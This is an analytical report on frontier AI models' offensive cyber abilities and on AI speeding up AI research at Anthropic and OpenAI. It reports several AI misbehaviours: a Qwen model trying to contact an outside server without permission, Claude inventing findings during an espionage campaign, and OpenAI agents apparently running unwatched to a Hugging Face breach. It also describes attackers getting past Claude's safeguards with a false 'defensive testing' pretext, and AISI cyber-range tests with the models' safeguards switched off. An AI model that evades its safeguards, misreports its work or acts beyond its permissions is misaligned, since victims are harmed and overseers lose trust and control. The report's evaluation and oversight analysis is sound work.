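*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, divides an attack into seven stages, from scouting the target to taking control of its network. The attack draws on all three abilities. Finding an unnoticed flaw takes multi-step reasoning, because a programmer's mistake is dangerous only if an outsider can reach it through some chain of conditions. The attacker then needs coding skill to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make a computer do something its owner didn't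 intend. Getting from the first computer to the valuable ones takes many steps, and what the attacker finds on each machine may change the next move. An agent with enough autonomy can keep going without waiting for a person to decide.

Attackers can often skip part of this work. Somebody with a stolen password needs neither a new flaw nor an exploit.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next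 best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck. If a model's true success rate were 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. This is better evidence of progress because no model had solved that range before.

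A small gain in per-step reliability could explain the whole improvement. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would finish in 30% of attempts, and one that got each step right 98.4% of the time would finish in 60%. The Decoder reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the full simulation.

The Last Ones is easier than most real targets. The network has no active defenders or defensive software, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also starts the models inside the network and tells them to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

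### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them, which simulates the network of a fictional research company. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The table combines AISI's descriptions with run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

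| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Automated defensive software | No | Yes |
| People or AI responding to the attack | No | No |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Closer to internal systems than AISI intended, but with no login |
| Complete solutions | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, later 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

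An unrelated fault cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would have such a streak about one time in twenty. But the difference between its results and Sol's is far too large to be chance.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which may refer to a single run. AISI gave the models a goal but no method. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This is the kind of planning that matters for risk, because the models had no known attacks to repeat.

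AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget, a better harness or a human guide might improve them. That is a fair description of the models' capability, but the results may overstate how often the models would succeed against a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. An error in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small, with no real users and nobody monitoring it.

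Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, said the tests provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both points can be true, because many organisations have neither a hardened network nor a capable security team.

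### How fast cyber tasks are getting longer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses METR's method on a set of smaller, self-contained problems to estimate time horizons for cyber tasks, or the length of task that models can complete. Its first public trends report put the doubling time at roughly eight months, as an upper bound. By February 2026, AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth in task length from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

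The two estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. AISI's published chart for the eight-month figure goes back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024. The newer estimate ranges only from 4.1 to 5.0 months when any single model is excluded, and METR's data for software tasks give 4.2 months over a similar period.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by so much that AISI could not measure them properly. Only six of AISI's problems take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges. AISI keeps the limit because without it models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. It timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. There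 is good evidence that progress is rapid, but AISI says it can't tell whether the latest jump is the start of a faster trend.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI has its own scale for these abilities, part of a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the "High" level, and GPT-6 Astra went beyond it to "Critical", according to SecurityWeek. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that a model can qualify in either of two ways:

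- It finds previously unknown flaws in hardened systems and develops working exploits for them, without human help.
- It devises and carries out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general objective.

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's makers, so called because they have had no time to fix it. Finding and exploiting zero-days mainly requires reasoning and writing code, while carrying out a whole attack from a general objective also requires working autonomously for a long time. "Critical" describes what a model can do with suitable tools and access, not how likely it is to attack anyone.

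The most direct evidence for the rating came from expert testing. noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* reports that Astra, without its usual safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in hardened web browsers. It could also write exploits that gained extra privileges on hardened operating systems. These findings closely fit the definition. On a benchmark of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code), Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and Sol solved 55.9%. OpenAI also built a test from flaws dating from June to August 2026, which were less likely to be in a model's training data.

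Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more cautious. It reported that Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Such findings depend heavily on what each tester counts as hardened, since a browser and a company network need different defences. AISI's later result with Zero Energy supports OpenAI's rating, because Astra took over a hardened network when given only an objective.

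Irregular also tested evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, although Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. Evasion was the only skill that did not improve. It is also the skill an attacker would need most against an alert security team, and Zero Energy barely tested it.

The version of the model that customers get differs from the one AISI tested. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests that use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can keep rewording a refused request.

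### Espionage with Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic claimed that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the operation and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Booz Allen Hamilton describes it as the first large spying campaign "conducted almost entirely by AI".

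This percentage is hard to interpret. If an agent sends thousands of routine requests while a person picks the victim and decides what to steal, the agent has done almost all the work by volume, but the person has made the most important choices. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, Claude reported having login details that did not work and presented public information as secret. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which limited how much they could leave to it.

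Outside researchers doubted the whole account. Some complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack that other defenders could use to check it. Others found it hard to believe that criminals were getting so much more out of the model than honest users. AISI's results in 2026 make Anthropic's claim more plausible, but they come from newer models and cannot confirm what happened in 2025.

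### The water utility in Monterrey

Liu reports that Kurt Gaudette of Dragos gave senators a simpler example in September. An AI system directed an attacker towards the network controlling a water utility's equipment in Monterrey, Mexico, then rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

Choosing the right network took some knowledge, which the attacker may have lacked and the AI apparently supplied. The rest of the attack took only persistence, and the utility stopped it with a precaution that costs almost nothing. Gaudette warned that many small and midsize American utilities still lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. His company sells security to such utilities, but an attack stopped by so basic a precaution does little to promote its services.

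### The PHP flaws

The most disruptive episode of the year began in mid-August, when researchers at two security companies, Calif and Wiz, used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of roughly 70% of websites. An attacker could use the flaws to run commands on a server without logging in. The flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, according to NDTV Profit's *Government Websites Go Offline In Europe After Critical PHP Flaws Uncovered*.

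Wiz's researchers said the mistakes had been in PHP for decades, but that turning them into an exploit took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that they credited AI with making the chain much easier to find. Wiz belongs to Google's parent company and used a Google model, so it had some reason to praise the tools. But both companies also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A model that can't take over a network alone can still help an expert find a flaw in much of the world's web software, and tests of autonomous attacks don't measure that danger.

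PHP's maintainers planned to release fixes on 22 October. Details of the flaw spread through online forums before then, and Calif accidentally published a video of a working exploit two days early, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. The maintainers brought the release forward to 21 October, but somebody had already posted code, claiming it could exploit any affected server.

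Governments from Australia to Finland took websites offline as AI uncovered flaws in code. Several organisations said their shutdowns were preventive, and Australia's cybersecurity agency said it knew of no one exploiting the flaws. Singapore's agency knew of no local website that hackers had taken down, but it cited reports of "widespread exploitation attempts", according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026). Much of the visible disruption therefore came from defensive shutdowns, though the attacks could have done far more damage without them.

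### The senators' letter and the record

Senators Cantwell and Rounds cited the PHP flaws as evidence when they asked for stronger defences in their letter of 18 November. AI did find the flaws, but defenders were using the AI. The letter's other examples are weaker. One is a report by the Canadian company Cohere that a Chinese-made Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without permission during a test, which has little to do with finding flaws in software. Another is a set of data breaches at Japanese companies, but criminals stole data long before they had AI, so a breach alone is not evidence that AI played a part.

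The senators' most alarming example is rogue AI disrupting banking services. They may have meant that week's software problem at JPMorgan Chase, but the US homeland security chief had said the day before that the recent outages were not cyberattacks. If they meant a different bank, they would need to name it and show what the AI did.

The senators also wrote that defences are not keeping pace. The Straits Times reports that the number of software flaws discovered worldwide is on track to roughly double in 2026 from the previous year's record. This supports their point that AI makes flaws easier to find, but it does not show that defences are falling behind, because the count includes flaws that defenders find and repair.

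Stronger evidence came after the letter. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, which also describes a major AI-fuelled attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The Jakarta Post also lists the Canadian government and the European Commission as recent targets. Such a large jump in a single month is hard to dismiss, even though "AI-assisted" may cover anything from an agent running the attack to a criminal asking a chatbot to polish an email, and victims may have become more likely to suspect AI.

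### Faster attacks or new ones

In 2025 the NCSC predicted that until 2027 AI would mostly improve existing methods of attack "rather than creating novel threat vectors", according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly described AI as unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Gaudette told senators the same about attacks on industrial systems. The agency's figures fit this view. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of real accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

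The argument that AI has brought something new to attacks rests on Zero Energy, where the models devised techniques that nobody had given them, and on the PHP exploit. After AISI's announcement, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). However, the PHP flaws were new examples of a familiar danger, since attackers have long looked for ways to run their own commands on other people's servers, and the models devised their Zero Energy techniques in a test. So far, the "faster and cheaper" view describes real attacks better.

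That view is less comforting than it sounds, because a lower price brings in new victims. An attack pays if

p × V > C,

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker gains from a success, and C is the cost of an attempt. Twenty hours of expert work at $150 an hour cost $3,000. If one attempt in ten succeeds, only a victim worth more than $30,000 is worth attacking. At $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, the threshold falls to $1,680. The two costs come from different ranges, and real criminals have other expenses, so these numbers are only an illustration. But a small business that was safe because it wasn't worth a skilled person's time could lose that protection without anybody inventing a new kind of attack.

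Experts told CNBC that attackers can now find and use flaws within hours, down from weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times. Installing security updates every Friday was sensible when attackers took that long, but Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours.

### Attackers' gains and defenders' gains

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages, such as being able to read their own source code and test their systems without hiding. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in a copy of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real ones. The PHP researchers also had a two-month lead over any attackers who first learned of the flaws in October.

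Defenders still have to fix a flaw after it is found. PHP's maintainers had to write a patch, and then the operators of millions of websites had to install it. The Straits Times reports that some sites could stay vulnerable for days or months. An attacker needs only one unpatched site. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but it does much less to shorten delays caused by managers who won't allow downtime or offices with nobody to do the work.

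Safeguards on the best models give defenders some extra time, but attackers can avoid them by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and that the gap has since narrowed. The Decoder puts it at about four months on short tasks and seven on the ranges. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind has a horizon a little over half as long as the best model's. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps after the same lag.

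The balance probably favours defenders who write their own software and can update it quickly, but it probably favours attackers where the equipment is old. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology on a large scale. If a control system's maker no longer issues fixes, using AI to find a flaw in it does not help a utility much. Haigh advises organisations to take systems offline if they cannot scan, fix or monitor them, but a water company may depend on such a system every day.

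## AI systems that help to build AI systems

The coding skill that helped researchers find the PHP flaws also helps build AI models, because training and testing a model takes a lot of software. AP's reporter was probably referring to this automation of AI research when she wrote that models were "writing their own internal code". But writing code is only one part of AI research, and people still do a much larger share of some other parts.

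### What models do now and what people still do

Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model would learn more from a different mix of training texts. Somebody has to decide that the question is worth the computing time, write the programs for the experiment, start the training runs, fix them when they crash, and judge whether the result is good enough to use.

Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its shared programs, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited. Engineers direct and review the work instead of writing the code themselves, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

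Models also help run experiments. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power than in 2025. Its agents still needed human help to launch most training runs.

Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In METR's speedrun, the best agents gained only 1% or 1.5%, because volunteers had already spent two years making the code faster. The 52-fold gain is good evidence that Claude has improved, but it doesn't mean that Claude could speed up Anthropic's real training runs by nearly as much.

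People still choose what to study, and OpenAI says its staff decide whether to scale up a system. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could give a model good research taste. But the company says that big new ideas come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from incremental work of the kind Claude does well.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention. No company claims that this has happened. Others, such as Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, use the term more loosely for a loop in which each model helps the next one arrive sooner. People can still make all the important decisions in such a loop, so two people can agree on the facts but disagree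 about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the work AI does on AI research tasks, from AL0, where it plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person oversees it. Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February and 26% in August. It had at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work but had not reached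 AL5 in any area.

"Leads" could easily mislead readers into thinking that Claude decides what to work on, as a research leader does. Somebody else assigns the tasks that Claude leads. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and a model might rate a similar model's work too highly.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate. OpenAI later estimated that the system's unaided success rate was well below half even on tasks of four to eight hours, so it needs a lot of supervision. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

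By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. These figures show that the company finds agents valuable, or expects to, but they do not measure how much faster its models are improving.

### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

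If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

If AI does 80 days' worth of a 100-day project ten times faster, that part takes 8 days. The remaining work still takes 20 days, so the whole project takes 28 days, which makes it about 3.6 times faster rather than ten.

The unchanged work now fills 71% of the schedule. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 20 days, a fivefold gain. Extending the tenfold speed-up to another 10 days of work would instead cut the total to 19 days. Past a certain point, a company therefore gains more when AI takes on new kinds of work than when it gets faster at the work it already does. This is a good reason to watch Anthropic's index more closely than its line counts.

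This formula simplifies real research. Teams do many jobs at the same time, and they run more experiments when experiments become easier to run. But the formula explains how a company's engineers could produce eight times as much code while its models improve only twice as fast.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them little thought and partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

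In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey in a review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and added that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers. In METR's own survey that month, people reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026).

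### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

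According to its own summary, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, METR saw material that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used for training, staff numbers, internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

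The table shows how the answer changes with the data and method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment for October 2026 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
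| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR says its figure is higher than the one published with Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that the pace changed only once, in a single jump at Claude Mythos. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test.

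METR adds two reasons why the true figure might be lower. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI has improved most on those. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison.

A bigger problem is that outsiders can't see much of the report. METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it might still disagree.

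In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but called them the right choice. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Naam calls the redactions "irresponsible", coming from a company that expects AI to double its pace soon. McCandlish's reason is serious if the details would help rivals go faster, but he admits that they are also commercially valuable, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration decided each cut.

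### What the 80% is a share of

METR judges that AI caused most of the increase in speed as of October 2026, perhaps about 80%. This estimate is not the share of research that AI does or AI's share of Anthropic's total progress, and it is unrelated to Claude's 80% share of the code.

If Anthropic now progresses twice as fast as before, AI's 80% share of the acceleration equals 0.8 times the earlier pace, or 40% of current progress. If it progresses 1.3 times as fast, AI adds only 0.24 times the earlier pace, and if it progresses three times as fast, AI adds 1.6 times. The 80% figure is therefore consistent with either a modest effect or a very large one.

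METR arrived at this figure partly by ruling out alternatives. It is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The company's index fits this, since as late as February Claude was already helping with the research but led almost none of it.

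METR's staff also heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work. They saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarises the report as finding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, since a company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already shown to work. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives him some support, because it suggests that the whole field sped up less than Anthropic did. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Catching up also explains the latest results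 poorly, because Anthropic's three unreleased models are better than any the public has seen.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, has a more specific objection. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI lets them produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research,

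software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is computing power for research. Once he counts the extra computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

For example, if AI doubles L and the company doubles C, progress doubles. Doubling L alone would have raised progress by only 46%, and doubling C alone by 37%. The remaining 17 percentage points appear only when both increase. AI's share of the credit is therefore 46% without these points and 63% with them. If the company bought the extra computers only because AI had given its researchers more to test, one could say that AI caused the whole increase.

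Part of the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli is about how to divide credit, and data can't settle that part. METR's finding about training compute doesn't by itself rebut Tadepalli's argument, which is about compute for experiments.

The formula gives another reason to doubt the staff polls. With no extra computing power, 12 times as much research labour would make progress almost four times as fast, which is above even METR's upper figure of three. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly considers an earlier claim of a fourfold gain very unlikely. Such a gain would be as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard.

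There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025. AI is also likely to have contributed substantially, given that METR's staff saw much more than its critics did and had no payment at stake. But the 80% figure is a judgment that outsiders cannot check, and a share nearer to half would fit the public evidence about as well.

### Anthropic's threshold

It matters whether the true figure is just below or just above two, because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research. Rodriguez says the company plans to have taken specific steps by that point to make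 its models harder to steal and to monitor what happens inside its own AI development.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the company's risk report was less definite. That version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

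By November Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. The measurements can't settle the question, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends both below and above the threshold of two. METR also compared the new pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and the policy would set a higher bar if Anthropic had sustained faster progress in an earlier period. Because reaching a factor of two would require costly precautions, the company has an incentive to interpret uncertain evidence as falling just short, so someone else should probably make the assessment.

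### Why faster research worries lawmakers

Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo both told senators that AI could soon do all the work of developing AI. One concern is that people would have less time to find faults in each model before it started helping to build the next. OpenAI says that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that it can't assume safety work will keep pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants mandatory safety rules and hopes AI companies will slow down voluntarily.

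Another reason is that people already see only a tiny part of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. These counts alone can't show whether the agents behave well or the monitors miss things.

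Whether AI progress would become too fast for people to keep up with depends on how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next. Suppose each generation makes research s times faster, but the next one takes d times as much research to produce. The time between generations then changes by a factor of d/s. If s is 2 and d is 1.5, the gaps shrink from 12 months to 9 and then to less than 7, and an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years. If s is only 1.2, AI still speeds up research, but the gaps grow to 15 months and then to almost 19.

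Nobody has published good measurements of s or d. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times about particular bottlenecks and says it is not confident. Anthropic removed the analysis of these bottlenecks from the public report.

The most alarming claims are forecasts. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's data on automation and expects Claude to lead most of the company's research by mid-2027. He thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. His projection relies on an index that was near zero in February 2026. Forecasters can also be too cautious, as when Greenblatt expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

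Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have backed it. According to the statement, society may need the option to slow down, but competition discourages any one company or country from doing so alone.

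Slowing AI development may take more than pausing work on a single model. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week, but researchers' increased use of computing for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Based on his analysis, Tadepalli favours rules that limit the total computing a company can use for research, and OpenAI's experience is a good reason to consider them.

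## Whether these abilities are a present danger

Automated research is mainly a worry about models that nobody has built yet. The argument that existing models are already dangerous needs four premises:

1. Current systems have the ability to do serious damage.
2. People use this ability, or agents show it, outside tests, through misuse or unauthorised action.
3. Existing defences do not stop enough of it.
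4. The harm is serious, and greater than people would cause without AI.

If all four are true, the abilities are a danger now. Serious harm must be reasonably likely with today's systems and defences, but a disaster need not have happened already, just as a bridge with a cracked support is dangerous before it falls.

The premises also have to hold for the same kind of harm. AISI's Zero Energy range provides evidence of ability, and the attempted break-in at Monterrey's water utility provides evidence of use. Together they do not show a danger to water supplies, because nobody has shown that the attacker in Monterrey had a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

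### Ability, reliability and cheap attempts

The best evidence of ability is Astra's record on Zero Energy, which comes from a tester with no model to sell.

Gary Marcus's complaint about METR's chart, that 50% success is not reliable performance, is the most common objection. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have also tried to measure a "capability-reliability gap", according to Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays. Whether this gap protects anyone depends on what a failure costs. If an attack succeeds with probability p, and an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

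P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time. The chance is lower if one model keeps trying the same target. Attempts on ten different companies are probably closer to independent, and many criminals don't mind which company they get into.

Low reliability does protect a victim when a failure exposes the attempt. Suppose each failure has a chance d of alerting the victim, who then shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's overall chance becomes

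P = p(1 − q^n)/(1 − q), where q = (1 − p)(1 − d).

The table gives the result for ten attempts at 20% each.

| Chance that a failure exposes the attacker | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

Good monitoring can therefore reduce an attacker's chances more than a weaker model would. With no monitoring, halving the success rate to 10% still leaves the attacker a 65% chance. An alarm that catches half of all failures leaves about half that chance. OpenAI's agents could fail for days before they reached Hugging Face because nobody was watching them closely. They might have had much less time against an alert security team, since even Astra is still weak at evading detection.

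An AI's failures also protect people when each attempt is expensive, or when the attacker can't tell success from failure, as when Claude gave attackers invented login details in 2025. In ordinary work, though, unreliability is a hazard, for example when an agent managing a live database deletes things by mistake.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a different objection. He has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because learning to predict text gives them too little understanding of the physical world. He may be right, but a program doesn't need human-level intelligence to break into a web server or win at chess. His view is a good reason to doubt forecasts of superintelligence, but it does little to undermine results that AISI has already measured.

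### What companies gain from alarm

Some people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Willison (2026) linked to a commentary on whether the Hugging Face breach was the first runaway AI agent "or a very bad marketing stunt". In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the security company Recorded Future also complains of inflated claims about such events.

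Companies have reasons to exaggerate. A model that sounds powerful attracts investors and customers, and talk of autonomy may help a company avoid blame. *Product liability*, a DT Next editorial, argues that by calling their programs autonomous, companies suggest that nobody can hold them to the usual standards of responsibility. It compares their tone to that of parents disclaiming responsibility for their teenagers.

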